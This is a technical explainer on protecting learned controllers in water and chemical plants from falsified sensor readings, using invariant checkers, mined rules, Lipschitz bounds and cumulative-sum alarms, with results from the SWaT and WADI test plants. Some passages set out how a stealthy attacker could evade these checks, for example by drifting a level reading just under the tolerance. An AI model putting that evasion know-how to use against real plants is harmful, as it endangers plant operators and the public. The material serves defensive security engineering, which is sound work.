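# Invariant checkers and Lipschitz constraints as defences for learned controllers in industrial plants

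## Learned controllers in process plants and how false readings reach them

Invariant checkers and Lipschitz constraints are two defences for industrial plants in which a learned controller sets the valves and pumps. A learned controller is a program that gets its rule for choosing actions from training, on data or in a simulator, rather than from a programmer. The rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes. Like any controller, a learned controller acts on sensor readings, so anyone who can falsify the readings has some influence over the plant. If the controller is a neural network, a very small change to the readings may be enough to alter its actions. Neural networks that classify images can change their answer when someone alters a picture by amounts too small to see, and a network that reads levels and pressures is the same kind of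 mathematical object.

An invariant checker tests readings and actuator states while the plant runs. It raises an alarm when they break a rule that holds throughout normal operation, for example that a tank does not empty while more water flows in than out. A Lipschitz constraint limits how much the network's output can change when a reading changes by a given amount. Engineers can prove such a limit with semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation.

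### From sensor to valve

In a cyber-physical system, networked sensors, computers and actuators run a physical process. In a water plant, for example, a level sensor converts the height of the water into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer in a cabinet near the equipment, converts that signal to a number, runs its control program on this and its other inputs, and sends commands to actuators such as valves and pumps. It commonly repeats this cycle many times a second.

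The usual program for a single loop is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It compares a reading with its target and calculates a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

Supervisory computers sit above the PLCs. They display readings to operators, pass down new targets, store past data and, in many plants, calculate targets for the control loops below. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the common layouts in its security guide. These include supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which often oversee equipment spread over long distances, and distributed control systems (DCS), which typically run one large site such as a refinery.

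A false reading affects the layers above the point where it enters. If it enters between the sensor and the PLC, it reaches the control program, the operator's screen and the historical record. If it enters between the PLC and the supervisory computer, the PLC still has the true value, and only the programs and people above it receive the false one. A learned controller can run at the PLC's level or above it.

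### What a neural network may be doing there

A neural network can choose the control actions itself, taking in readings and outputting a valve position or pump speed. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, distinguishes in its product range between AI that sets the valve directly, AI that sets the target for an existing PID loop, and AI that only suggests a target to an operator. The distinction matters for safety because there is still a PID loop between the AI and the valve in the second case, and a person in the third.

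A neural network can also serve as the plant model in model predictive control. At each step, the controller starts from the current readings, uses the model to predict the outcomes of many possible sequences of actions, and scores each one, for example by its distance from the target and the amount of valve movement required. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes fresh readings and plans again. Plants have run this way for decades with models that engineers wrote by hand or fitted with simple statistics. Where the chemistry is hard to model in those ways, a neural network can learn the model from data.

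Every action then depends on the network's predictions, although the network does not choose the actions itself. A false reading shifts the starting point of all the predictions, and because each predicted state feeds the next prediction, the error can grow with each step. This is one reason to train such models with a limit on their Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a function's output change to its input change.

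A network used for anomaly detection learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them, but it does not control the plant. Only a network that chooses actions or predicts the plant's behaviour for a planner does that. Fooling a detector causes a missed or false alarm, and an experiment that demonstrates this does not show whether the plant's state would have changed. Applying evidence about detectors to controllers therefore requires care.

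### Learned control in commercial use

The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Neither PID nor the plant's model-based control could manage two of its valves, largely because rain and snow kept disturbing the temperatures, so operators worked them by hand. In August 2020 Yokogawa and the owner, JSR, set out to automate the valves with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

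They built a simulator from the plant's design information and let the algorithm practise on it. They compared the resulting control model with past operating data and then with live data, asking among other things whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. During that evaluation the operators typed the proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. Direct control followed, for 35 days without a break from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with the plant's existing interlocks still in force. (An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold.)

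JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. The company formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after running it for close to a year. By their own account, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control.

Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* described the controller as an ordinary part of the job and said it keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level. They were relaxed about failure, saying "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation." But staff used to set this column's two valves by hand, so going back presumably means relying on a skill they now practise less. They also recalled that during the first 35 days, operators kept telephoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The staff tell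 this as a story about growing confidence, but it also suggests that an operator who sees an odd valve movement will struggle to tell a good control action from a response to a false reading.

In February 2023, Yokogawa began offering the algorithm as a service for edge controllers, which are small industrial computers close to the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). In October 2025, it announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, after a three-phase introduction (Yokogawa, 2025). Yokogawa initially reported that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and around 5 per cent less power, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

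Yokogawa announced in a Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), that version R7.02 of CENTUM, its plant-wide control system, would go on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions, including learned control, as standard. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automated French news digest, the AI control block runs inside the field control station, the same controller that executes the PID loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. The digest also reports that Yokogawa has deployed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. It is unclear how many of those sites will upgrade and switch the function on.

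R7.02 also includes what Yokogawa calls AI estimation, which Le Fil IA describes as a software sensor that infers a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. The estimate controls nothing by itself, but any false readings used to produce it also affect a controller or operator who acts on it.

These deployments use an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which Yokogawa describes as reinforcement learning but does not call a neural network. Kernel methods generally compute their output from the similarity between the present situation and stored examples. An invariant checker works the same way whatever type of algorithm the controller uses, but the methods for proving Lipschitz bounds mostly rely on the layered structure of neural networks, so an assessor cannot assume that they apply here.

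Yokogawa's accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili also do not mention any trial with falsified readings. The checks at Yokkaichi covered past data, live data, product quality and a year of weather. They are good evidence of stable control when sensor readings are genuine, but little evidence of how the controller would respond to falsified ones.

### Adversarial inputs and where they enter

An adversarial input is a reading that someone has altered so that a learned component gives a harmful output. It differs from a fault because it is deliberate. The direction of a drifting sensor's error depends on its electronics, whereas an attacker can choose the direction and timing that do the most damage.

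False readings also mislead PID loops, but engineers can foresee the effect more easily there than with a neural network. Whoever tuned a proportional controller knows its gain, in litres per second for each millimetre of error, and can calculate what a false 20 mm will do. A neural network has no such explicit gain. Its output may barely respond to a reading over most of the range and change steeply in a part that nobody has checked.

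Falsehood can get in at three places:

- **The sensor channel**, anywhere between the instrument and the program that uses the reading. The controller may work exactly as designed and still act wrongly, because it is answering a question about a plant that does not exist.
- **The actuator command**, after the controller has issued it. The readings can all be true and the network's output correct, and the valve still goes somewhere else. A limit on the network's sensitivity gives no protection here.
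- **The training data**, long before the controller goes into service. The readings on the day of the harm may be perfectly honest.

How easily false readings can enter the training data depends on how the vendor builds the controller. A diagram in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication for refiners, shows the life cycle of a Yokogawa control model. The customer's site sends two years of process history to a system that generates a simulator from it, reinforcement learning on the simulator produces the controller, and the controller goes back to the site. Falsified records in that history could distort the simulator, and the controller would then learn to run a plant slightly different from the real one. The Yokkaichi simulator came from design information, which leaves less room for such distortion, but the later checks against past operating data still relied on the plant's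 records.

Anyone claiming that a defence works therefore needs to specify which channels the attacker can alter, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network and the checker. A checker that catches an attacker with access to one level sensor may miss one who can also alter the flow readings to match. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on the general problem, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

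### The test plants: SWaT and WADI

Testing falsified readings on a working refinery is risky, so most experiments on invariants use two small but real water plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) purifies water in six stages, each with its own PLC, and produces about 19 litres a minute. WADI (Water Distribution) moves water through tanks and pipes to simulated consumers. The university's iTrust research centre has released logs from both plants, covering normal operation and staged attacks. The main SWaT data set has seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

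Both plants have real pumps, sensor noise and valves that take time to open, all of which a simulation can easily leave out. However, their PLCs run hand-written control logic. A result from SWaT is therefore evidence about the checker and about water treatment, but it applies to learned controllers only to the extent that the experimenters put one in the control loop.

### A tank with fixed numbers

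The defences are easier to follow on a smaller system than SWaT, so this example uses a water tank with straight sides and a base of 2 square metres. Its target level is 800 mm and it overflows at 1,100 mm. Customers draw 2 litres per second. Every 10 seconds, a neural network receives the level reading and sets the inflow between 0 and 5 litres per second.

One millimetre of depth over 2 square metres is 0.002 cubic metres, or 2 litres. If the inflow exceeds the demand by 1 litre per second, the tank gains 10 litres in a 10-second step, and 10 litres at 2 litres per millimetre is 5 mm. So, with both flows in litres per second,

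new level (mm) = old level (mm) + 5 × (inflow − 2).

| Inflow (L/s) | Surplus (L/s) | Change per step | Starting from 800 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +15 mm | overflows after 20 steps (3 min 20 s) |
| 3 | +1 | +5 mm | overflows after 60 steps (10 min) |
| 2.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 mm | overflows after 600 steps (1 h 40 min) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | stays at 800 mm |
| 0 | −2 | −10 mm | empty after 80 steps (13 min 20 s) |

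Suppose an attacker can falsify the level reading by up to 20 mm, and holds it 20 mm too low. A well-behaved controller brings the reading to 800 mm and keeps it there, so the true level is 820 mm and nothing spills. A constant error in this direction would have to be 300 mm to raise the true level to the rim.

That reassurance depends on the controller requesting no more than 2 litres per second once the reading has passed 800 mm, in which case the level stops rising at or soon after 820 mm. The tank can overflow with the error within 20 mm only if, at nearly every level between 820 and 1,100 mm, some reading within 20 mm of the true level makes the network request more than 2 litres per second. Any sensible hand-written rule excludes this, but a trained network may not, because training that kept the tank near its target will have included few levels around 1,000 mm. The network's behaviour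 at those levels is unknown until somebody tests it or proves a limit.

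## Deriving invariants from plant designs, operating logs and control code

Engineers can build an invariant checker without knowing how the network behaves near 1,000 mm, because the checker uses only readings and actuator states. They do need a set of rules for it to check. A rule that follows from the volume of a tank still holds after a network replaces the old control program, but one extracted from the old program's logs may not.

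### What an invariant is

Suppose the plant records its state at regular time steps, and let x(t) be all the sensor readings and u(t) all the actuator states at step t. An invariant is a Boolean expression φ(x(t), u(t)) that is true at every step of normal operation. It joins simple comparisons (predicates), such as "level above 900 mm" or "pump on", with *and*, *or* and *not*. The checker evaluates φ at every step and raises an alarm if it is false.

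Many invariants have the form "if A, then B", written A ⇒ B and equivalent to "not A, or B". Such a rule is violated only when A is true and B is false, so a rule that starts "if the valve is open" gives no protection while the valve is closed.

A valve and the flow meter next to it give a simple example:

(valve open *and* flow > δ) *or* (valve closed *and* flow ≤ δ)

The flow threshold δ, ideally zero, had to be set by experiment. *Method of detecting cyber attacks on a cyber physical system* (2021), a patent on invariants for the SWaT plant, reports that the flow meters there showed a little flow even when no water was moving. The expression is false if the valve is open without flow or closed with flow. Either violation could come from a false reading or a physical fault, such as a blocked pipe or a leaking valve, and the expression alone can't distinguish them. The checker also has to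 ignore the seconds when the valve is moving.

The example tank's level equation is a mass balance, and adding a tolerance turns it into an invariant:

| level(t+1) − level(t) − 5 × (inflow(t) − 2) | ≤ T

where the tolerance T allows for sensor noise and small variations in demand. With an inflow of 3 litres per second the level should rise by 5 mm. If an attacker makes the reading 20 mm too low between one step and the next, it falls by 15 mm instead, and the discrepancy is 20 mm. One step later the same error is still there, but the reading again rises by 5 mm, and the rule holds. The mass balance therefore exposes a change in the error, not a constant error, and the checker has a single step in which to catch this one.

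What the rule can detect also depends on which inflow value the formula uses. With the value the network commanded, the rule can detect that a valve never received the command. If the formula uses a flow meter's reading instead, an attacker who can alter both the level and flow readings can evade the check by keeping them consistent.

Some rules need a time delay because equipment takes time to respond. An engineer might require the tank's valve to open within 30 seconds of the reading falling below 500 mm. The checker then has to store recent readings and valve states. It raises an alarm if the last four readings, taken 10 seconds apart, were all below 500 mm and the valve was closed at every one. The level in this tank falls 10 mm per step while the valve is closed, so it can drop a further 30 mm before the alarm.

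### Working from the design

Sridhar Adepu and Aditya Mathur, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, derived invariants by hand from their knowledge of the process. In *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016), they coded one invariant into one SWaT controller and tested it against three types of stealthy attack. They concluded from this small experiment that running such checks on an operating plant could be difficult.

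The patent describes a larger version. For each actuator, the engineer draws a graph of the conditions that require it to be on or off, and reads the rules from the graph. For instance, the first tank's inlet valve must be open when the tank's level is very low. A mass balance also predicts the level in each tank. Because single readings are noisy, the checker averages the gap between predicted and measured level over ten readings and compares the average with a limit of 0.55, set from runs without attacks. The PLCs run the rules alongside the control code.

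The experiments assumed an attacker who understands one stage of the plant and can alter two or more of its sensors or actuators. The rules detected every attack in the main series, nearly all of them immediately. Much of this success came from readings in neighbouring stages. An attacker can make the first stage's readings agree with one another, but the third stage's readings will still show that water is not arriving. The series did not include attacks timed for moments when equipment was between two settled states, and the results do not include a false-alarm rate.

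The inventors designed a further attack to get past the rules, and it succeeded. The attacker controlled the level reading of the first tank, which has no stage before it, and knew the flow rate well enough to keep that reading plausible. The tank overflowed into its drain without an alarm. The inventors proposed an extra rule that if the inlet valve is closed and the tank was full at the previous reading, it must still be full now. Hand-written rule sets tend to grow in this way, with each rule covering a case that somebody has thought of.

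Axiomatic design, Nam Pyo Suh's general method for designing systems, gives the search for invariants an order. The engineer lists each thing the plant must do, such as "track the water level of tanks", beside the equipment that does it. A matrix records which items depend on information from which others. For SWaT, the first version of this matrix has eight requirements, and breaking them down into individual pumps, valves and sensors gives 30. Each group of linked components is a candidate for a rule.

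The engineer next labels every combination of states within a group as normal or anomalous. For example, a valve that is open or closed and a tank level that is high or low have four combinations, and "open and high" is anomalous because the tank could overflow. A group of n two-state components has 2ⁿ combinations, so labelling a large group by hand is laborious. The engineer can instead label some of the combinations and train a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no checks, to label the rest. In one test with four components, a tree trained on 13 of the 16 combinations labelled all 16 correctly.

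This procedure produced eight checkers for SWaT and WADI. They detected all 13 attacks in the trial and raised no false alarms on seven days of normal SWaT logs and fourteen days of normal WADI logs. These results have limited generality because the attacks targeted components that the rules covered, and the checkers judged only settled actuator states. The checkers also reduce each level to a category, so a change from 820 to 830 mm breaks no rule if both readings count as "high". The method takes skilled labour, but it needs neither logs nor examples of attacks, and engineers can use it before the plant exists.

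Language models may reduce that labour. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of anomaly detection, lists using them to interpret technical documents as one way of deriving invariants. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong and Youssef, 2026) instead uses an off-the-shelf model as the detector. The model classifies network traffic as normal or critical and cites the parts of the message behind its decision. Using a model to draft rules has an advantage for safety work because the model can finish before the plant starts, and an engineer can then check every rule against the drawings and run it over old logs. A drafted rule can still be wrong because the manual is out of date or the model misread it, and a rule that never fires on normal logs may be too weak to detect anything.

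### Mining rules from logs

A working plant often already has long operating logs. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that extracts rules from such logs with very little engineering labour. The program converts each second of the log into a list of predicates true at that moment, then looks for predicates that always occur together.

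Actuator states are easy to convert because "pump on" and "pump off" are already predicates. A sensor reading can take any value, so the program has to find meaningful divisions. Suppose that before the network was installed, the example tank had an on/off controller that opened the valve fully when the reading fell to 750 mm and closed it when the reading reached 850 mm. The level would then rise by about 15 mm or fall by about 10 mm at almost every step, and a histogram of these changes would have two peaks.

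A Gaussian mixture model describes such data as a blend of bell curves, each with its own mean, spread and weight. Feng and colleagues fit models with different numbers of curves to each sensor's changes and keep the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Each curve supplies one predicate, so here there would be two: "the level is changing as it does during filling" and "the level is changing as it does during draining".

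A second set of predicates comes from the moments when an actuator switches. In the tank's old log, the valve always opens at a reading close to 750 mm, which gives one predicate for readings clearly below that value and one for those clearly above it. Where a switch depends on several sensors, a linear regression finds the combination, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant sensors to zero.

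The search for rules relies on a quantity called support. The support σ(X) of a set of predicates X is the fraction of time steps at which all of them are true. A rule X ⇒ Y qualifies only if

σ(X and Y) / σ(X) = 1,

so the log must contain no exception to it. If X occurred only twice, this could happen by luck. The set Z of all the predicates in the rule must therefore also satisfy

σ(Z) > max(γ × support of the rarest predicate in Z, θ).

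The threshold θ sets a minimum support for every rule, while γ, which is between 0 and 1, adjusts the requirement to how common the rule's own predicates are. The tank's old controller must have had the valve open 40 per cent of the time, because the valve delivers 5 litres per second and customers use 2. The rule "draining ⇒ valve closed" therefore has a support of about 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.32, the stricter settings that Feng and colleagues used on SWaT, the rule needs a support above 0.54, so it is kept. A rule about an emergency drain that opened in one step out of a hundred would be discarded, however important it was, because its support would be below θ.

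The program then lists the combinations with enough support, using the kind of algorithm that retailers run to find products that sell together. It discards any rule that a more complete rule already covers. To choose γ and θ, it tries many pairs on a separate part of the normal log and keeps the pair that yields the most rules without exceeding a chosen false-alarm rate.

Feng and colleagues mined rules from 12 days of WADI data and 5 days of SWaT data, set the thresholds on 2 more days from each plant, and tested the rules on recorded attacks. They compared the mined rules with 38 existing design-based rules for SWaT and 22 that they derived from WADI's design graphs with help from system operators. In the table, "strict" and "loose" refer to target false-alarm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

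| Plant and rule set | Rules | Attack data flagged | Normal data flagged | Attack types detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, from design | 22 | 46.5% | 0.60% | 14 of 15 |
| WADI, mined, strict | 3,259 | 41.1% | 0.02% | 14 of 15 |
| WADI, mined, loose | 45,847 | 47.4% | 0.21% | 15 of 15 |
| SWaT, from design | 38 | 75.9% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
| SWaT, mined, strict | 5,805 | 70.9% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 |
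| SWaT, mined, loose | 17,737 | 78.8% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |

The last column uses a lenient test, counting an attack type as detected if the rules flag a larger share of its data than of normal data. For the loose SWaT rules, that means any share above 0.12 per cent. With a threshold five times higher, they still detect 31 of 36 attack types, against 15 for the design rules, so their advantage holds. Because the plants log a reading every second, a false-alarm rate of 0.12 per cent amounts to about 104 seconds of false alarms a day.

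Mined rules improve on design rules partly because their thresholds are more precise. One WADI design rule required a valve to be off whenever a tank's level was below 60, and it caused 55 false alarms. The mined version put the threshold at about 59.04 and caused none. Mining also finds rules that an engineer working stage by stage would be unlikely to look for, since about 65 per cent of the mined SWaT rules connect stages that are not neighbours.

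The log has to be free of attacks and cover the plant's full range of operation, since anything missing from it may later cause an alarm. Anyone implementing the method should also check its outlier test. In the paper, a new sensor change counts as an outlier if its probability of belonging to each bell curve is lower than any value seen for that curve in training. But these probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all be lower, and the condition as printed can never hold. Using the heights of the curves instead would match the paper's description.

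### Learning from altered control code

Logs of normal operation contain no examples of things going wrong. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, produced such examples by making small random changes to copies of SWaT's PLC programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They ran the altered copies (mutants) in a simulator of the plant and kept the data that differed from what the correct program would have produced. Only 91 of the 700 mutants had any physical effect.

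A support vector machine, an algorithm that finds a boundary between two classes of examples, then learned to separate normal from abnormal data. Each example consisted of the water levels in five tanks at two moments, usually 250 milliseconds apart. A flat boundary classified 63 per cent of the test examples correctly, while a curved one reached 91 per cent. The curved boundary serves as the invariant, although engineers cannot read it as a rule.

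The paper calls normal data "positive", which reverses the usual meanings of sensitivity and specificity. Its sensitivity of 99.28 per cent means that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.72 per cent of normal examples. At that rate, a checker that tested one example every 250 milliseconds would raise a false alarm every 35 seconds on average. The specificity of 82.82 per cent means that about one abnormal example in six passed as normal. Chen and colleagues also sampled fresh normal runs to test whether the boundary was an invariant, which should always hold, but they required it to be right only 91.04 per cent of the time.

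In the attack trials, the classifier detected all 15 attacks on the network and 32 of 40 new code changes. The eight it missed barely changed the tank levels. In two of the network attacks, a level reading drifted by 1 mm per second, and the classifier responded only after the false reading had caused the controller to switch a pump or valve. The trials assumed that the plant's record contained the true levels while the PLC received false ones. If an attacker falsifies the readings at the sensor, the record is false too, and these results do not apply.

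Control code can also make rules derived from logs more precise. In *SAIN*, Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues used a PLC program to identify the phases of a process and then derived separate rules for each. In their miniature factory, a robot gripper moves sideways in some phases and must only rotate in another, when a sideways movement would drive it into a storage rack. Rules that cover all phases have to allow both movements, and a seven-second limit on the sideways movement does not solve the problem. On this factory and a simulated chemical plant, the phase-specific rules caught all 17 attacks with 2 per cent false positives. Rules derived by the method of Feng and colleagues caught 5, and timed rules caught 6. Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues were testing their own method, but their results suggest that the SWaT detection rates may not hold in a plant that works in distinct phases.

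### Checking actions against the control logic

If the control programs are available, a monitor can run them and compare the results with the commands the PLCs issue. SCADMAN, which Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018) describe in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, merges the programs of all the PLCs in a plant into one and runs it on a separate computer alongside a model of the physical process. In each cycle it checks whether the reported sensor readings agree with the model's prediction. It then uses the readings to compute which commands the PLCs should have issued, and raises an alarm if the actual commands differ.

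Small errors in the model could cause false alarms near a switching point, when the real level is just above the threshold and the predicted level is just below it. When a decision depends on a sensor, SCADMAN therefore runs the program three times, with the reading unchanged, with an error margin added, and with the margin subtracted. It accepts any command that at least one of the runs produces.

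On the SWaT data, the monitor detected all 36 attacks. With a 5 mm threshold for tank levels, it wrongly flagged 0.36 per cent of normal data, but adding the error margins eliminated these false alarms. The method requires access to the control programs, and converting them took considerable work because SWaT's six PLCs used proprietary formats. The guarantee holds only if at least one uncompromised PLC has a physical connection to the compromised ones and the PLCs have a secure channel to the monitor.

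A plant with a learned controller has no such program to merge. The closest substitute is a second copy of the network on a protected computer. Given the same readings, both copies should choose the same valve position, so a difference shows that somebody has altered the network or its command. But three runs are no longer enough to cover the error margin. A PLC program that compares a level with a threshold changes its behaviour only at that threshold, while a network's output may rise and fall anywhere between the three test points. A Lipschitz bound can limit this variation. If the bound is L litres per second per millimetre, a reading within 5 mm of the reported one can change the inflow by at most 5L litres per second.

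However, the copy does not provide an independent standard of correct behaviour. Unlike a PLC program, which records what engineers intended the plant to do, a network's weights record only the result of training. If a false reading makes the network open the valve at 1,000 mm, the copy does the same and the monitor detects no difference. Only the physical model or a separate safety rule can then raise the alarm.

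### Physical laws, safety limits and habits

Each way of deriving rules carries its own idea of an unusual action, and the arrival of a learned controller affects each differently.

| Origin of the rule | An action is unusual if | After a network takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Plant design | it contradicts how the designers meant the equipment to work together | physical rules stand; rules that copy old switching levels need review |
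| Operating logs | it never occurred alongside such readings in the log | harmless new behaviour may break many rules |
| Mutated code | the levels then move more as they do under a faulty program than under the correct one | the classifier needs new normal and abnormal examples |
| Known control logic | the correct programs would not issue it for any reading within the margin | the monitor needs a copy of the network and a limit on its output |

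Whether a rule still holds under a new controller depends on why it held under the old one. A physical law, such as the mass balance, holds under any controller. A safety limit holds because engineers require it, for example that the inflow may not exceed 2 litres per second once the reading passes 1,000 mm. Other rules held only because the old controller happened to work that way. It is hard to tell which kind a rule is from its source, because logs yield all three and a design document may present a convenient switching level as if it were a safety limit.

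In the tank example, habit rules learned from the old controller raise false alarms on a new one. Under the old on/off control, the level always rose 15 mm or fell 10 mm per step. A well-trained network holds the inflow at 2 litres per second and the level at 800 mm, which improves control and reduces wear on the valve. But the change in level is now close to zero, and neither bell curve fits it. A checker that tests for outliers flags it at every step. A checker that picks the nearer curve treats it as draining, finds the valve partly open, and reports a breach of "draining ⇒ valve closed". Operators who receive such alarms all day will learn to ignore the checker or will switch off the controller. At Yokkaichi, operators already wanted to stop the AI because it moved valves in ways they had never considered, and alarms from habit rules would have reinforced their objections.

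At two minutes per rule, an engineer would need about 109 hours to review WADI's smaller mined set, so finding the rules that only reflect control habits by hand is unrealistic. Simulation can sort most of the rules instead. Engineers run the plant model with several controllers that all keep it safe, including the new network, and note which rules break. A rule that holds under all of them is probably a physical constraint or a safety limit, while one that breaks may only reflect a control habit, provided the simulator's physics is good enough to trust.

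Logs from periods of careful manual operation also help to exclude false invariants. Mining keeps only rules that hold throughout the training data, so if the data includes a period when operators held the tank steady by hand, "draining ⇒ valve closed" won't become a rule.

Engineers should compare each suspect rule with the plant's design before deleting it, because a rule may also break when the network does something dangerous that nobody had written a limit for. *A Method of Generating Invariants for Distributed Attack Detection, and Apparatus Thereof*, another patent for water treatment, includes a step to validate mined rules against the design before use. Often, engineers should rewrite the rule rather than delete it. For example, "The valve is closed above 850 mm" was a habit of the old controller, but it also kept the tank from overflowing. A limit at 1,000 mm preserves that protection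 while letting the network keep the valve open at higher levels than the old controller did.

The remaining suspect invariants can run silently during commissioning, so engineers see each breach but operators receive no alarm. The physical rules and safety limits should stay active throughout. Otherwise, an attacker already present could cause breaches that engineers mistake for harmless operating habits, and the engineers would then remove the rules that detected the attack.

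Mining the new controller's logs restores some of the lost rules, but these too describe a controller's usual behaviour, and they may no longer hold after somebody retrains the network. The same applies to rules that include the control algorithm from the start, such as those in *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles*, which model a drone's or rover's physics and controller together.

Removing the rules that record operating habits also weakens detection. One rule mined from WADI data required two pumps to be off whenever a third was off. It flagged 95.46 per cent of the data from an attack that no design rule could reveal, without a false alarm. Nothing in the rule suggests a physical law, and it most likely reflected how the control program ran the pumps. It would be useless with a learned controller that ran them separately. Feng and colleagues did not sort their thousands of rules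 by kind, so their detection rates do not show how well a checker would perform without habit rules. An earlier comparison of rules from design and rules from data, summarised in the archive of CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, found neither source adequate alone and recommended combining them. The case for combining them is stronger with a learned controller, because the design-based rules may be the only ones still valid when the controller takes over.

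## Setting alarm thresholds and choosing the response to an alarm

Loosening the tolerance in a rule such as the mass balance reduces false alarms from noise but lets an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without breaking the rule.

### Counting false alarms

A checker that tests 23 rules every second makes 23 × 86,400 checks a day, or about 1.99 million. If one check in 100,000 fails without cause, operators get about 20 false alarms a day. If the plant is attacked once in ten years, they will deal with about 73,000 false alarms for each attack. Getting down to one false alarm a month would require a rate of about 1 in 60 million checks. Operators often get fewer alarms than this calculation gives, because a sticking valve may break the same rule for 20 seconds in a row, and the checker can report that as one event.

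The checker tests the example tank's single mass-balance rule every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day. Suppose that in normal operation the difference between the measured and predicted change in level follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm.

| Tolerance per step | False alarms | Time for an undetected drift to reach the rim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 23 a day | 33 minutes |
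| 2 mm | one every 2 days | 25 minutes |
| 2.5 mm | one every 200 days | 20 minutes |

The last column assumes an attacker who controls the level reading and makes it fall further behind the true level by exactly the tolerance at every step. With a tolerance of 2 mm, the network holds the reading at 800 mm while the true level rises 2 mm every 10 seconds. The level uses up the 300 mm margin in 150 steps, or 25 minutes, and no check fails. This attacker is stronger than the one in the earlier example, whose total error could not exceed 20 mm.

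Tightening the tolerance from 2.5 to 1.5 mm gains 13 minutes but multiplies the false alarms by more than 4,000, so it is not worthwhile. The real number of false alarms may be even higher, since plant data usually contain more large discrepancies than a bell curve predicts. Engineers should therefore count false alarms on logs of normal operation rather than rely on a formula.

### Adding up small discrepancies

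A discrepancy of 2 mm is unremarkable once, but very strange if it recurs at every step for 25 minutes. A cumulative-sum test (often called CUSUM) picks this up by keeping a running total. If r(k) is the discrepancy at step k,

S(0) = 0 and S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b).

The checker raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, and then resets S to zero. The allowance b must be larger than the average size of the discrepancy in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero. In the tank, that average is 0.4 mm, so an allowance of 0.5 mm is just enough. The results below are for a threshold of 10 mm and falsified readings that contain no noise of their own.

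| Error added to the reading | Time to alarm | Total error by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in one step | immediate | 20 mm |
| 2 mm per step | 70 seconds | 14 mm |
| 1 mm per step | 3.5 minutes | 21 mm |
| 0.6 mm per step | 17 minutes | 61 mm |
| 0.5 mm per step | no alarm | 300 mm after 100 minutes |

In n steps an attacker can add a drift of at most τ + nb without raising an alarm, so the test slows a hidden drift but cannot stop it. Using only the allowance b, the attacker needs 600 steps, or 100 minutes, to add 300 mm, which is four times as long as under the 2 mm tolerance. Using up the threshold τ as well shortens this to 97 minutes.

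Raising the threshold delays detection proportionally but reduces the probability of a false alarm exponentially, so high thresholds suit slow plants. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kPa and is unsafe above 3,000 kPa. A false pressure reading took about 20 hours to bring the reactor to that limit. They could therefore set thresholds high enough that 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each produced no false alarms, and still detect ordinary attacks within a couple of hours. Simulated attackers who knew the model and the thresholds stayed undetected for 20 hours but could not push the pressure past the limit in that time. The tank allows much less time for detection, because at full inflow it overflows in 3 minutes 20 seconds.

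Shrinking the allowance makes a hidden drift take longer, but flow meter errors can keep engineers from stretching it to days. Random errors are easier to deal with, because they cancel if the check keeps separate totals for positive and negative discrepancies. A faulty meter's error always has the same sign. If the outlet meter is wrong by 1 per cent of 2 litres per second, the calculated volume is wrong by 72 litres after an hour, which is 36 mm of depth, or 0.1 mm per step. With an allowance below 0.1 mm, the total would climb until the alarm went off, even without an attack. At exactly 0.1 mm, an attacker needs 8 hours 20 minutes to use up the margin, or about half that if the meter error is in the attacker's favour. To detect a slower drift, the plant needs another way of measuring the level, even if it is only a person with a dipstick once a shift.

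Another approach is to look for patterns in the discrepancies. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, check whether positive and negative discrepancies balance, and whether rises and falls occur in random order. They designed the monitor for vehicles, to run alongside a test of the discrepancies' size. A steady drift in the tank would fail the first check because every discrepancy has the same sign, but the flow meter's 1 per cent error would eventually fail it too.

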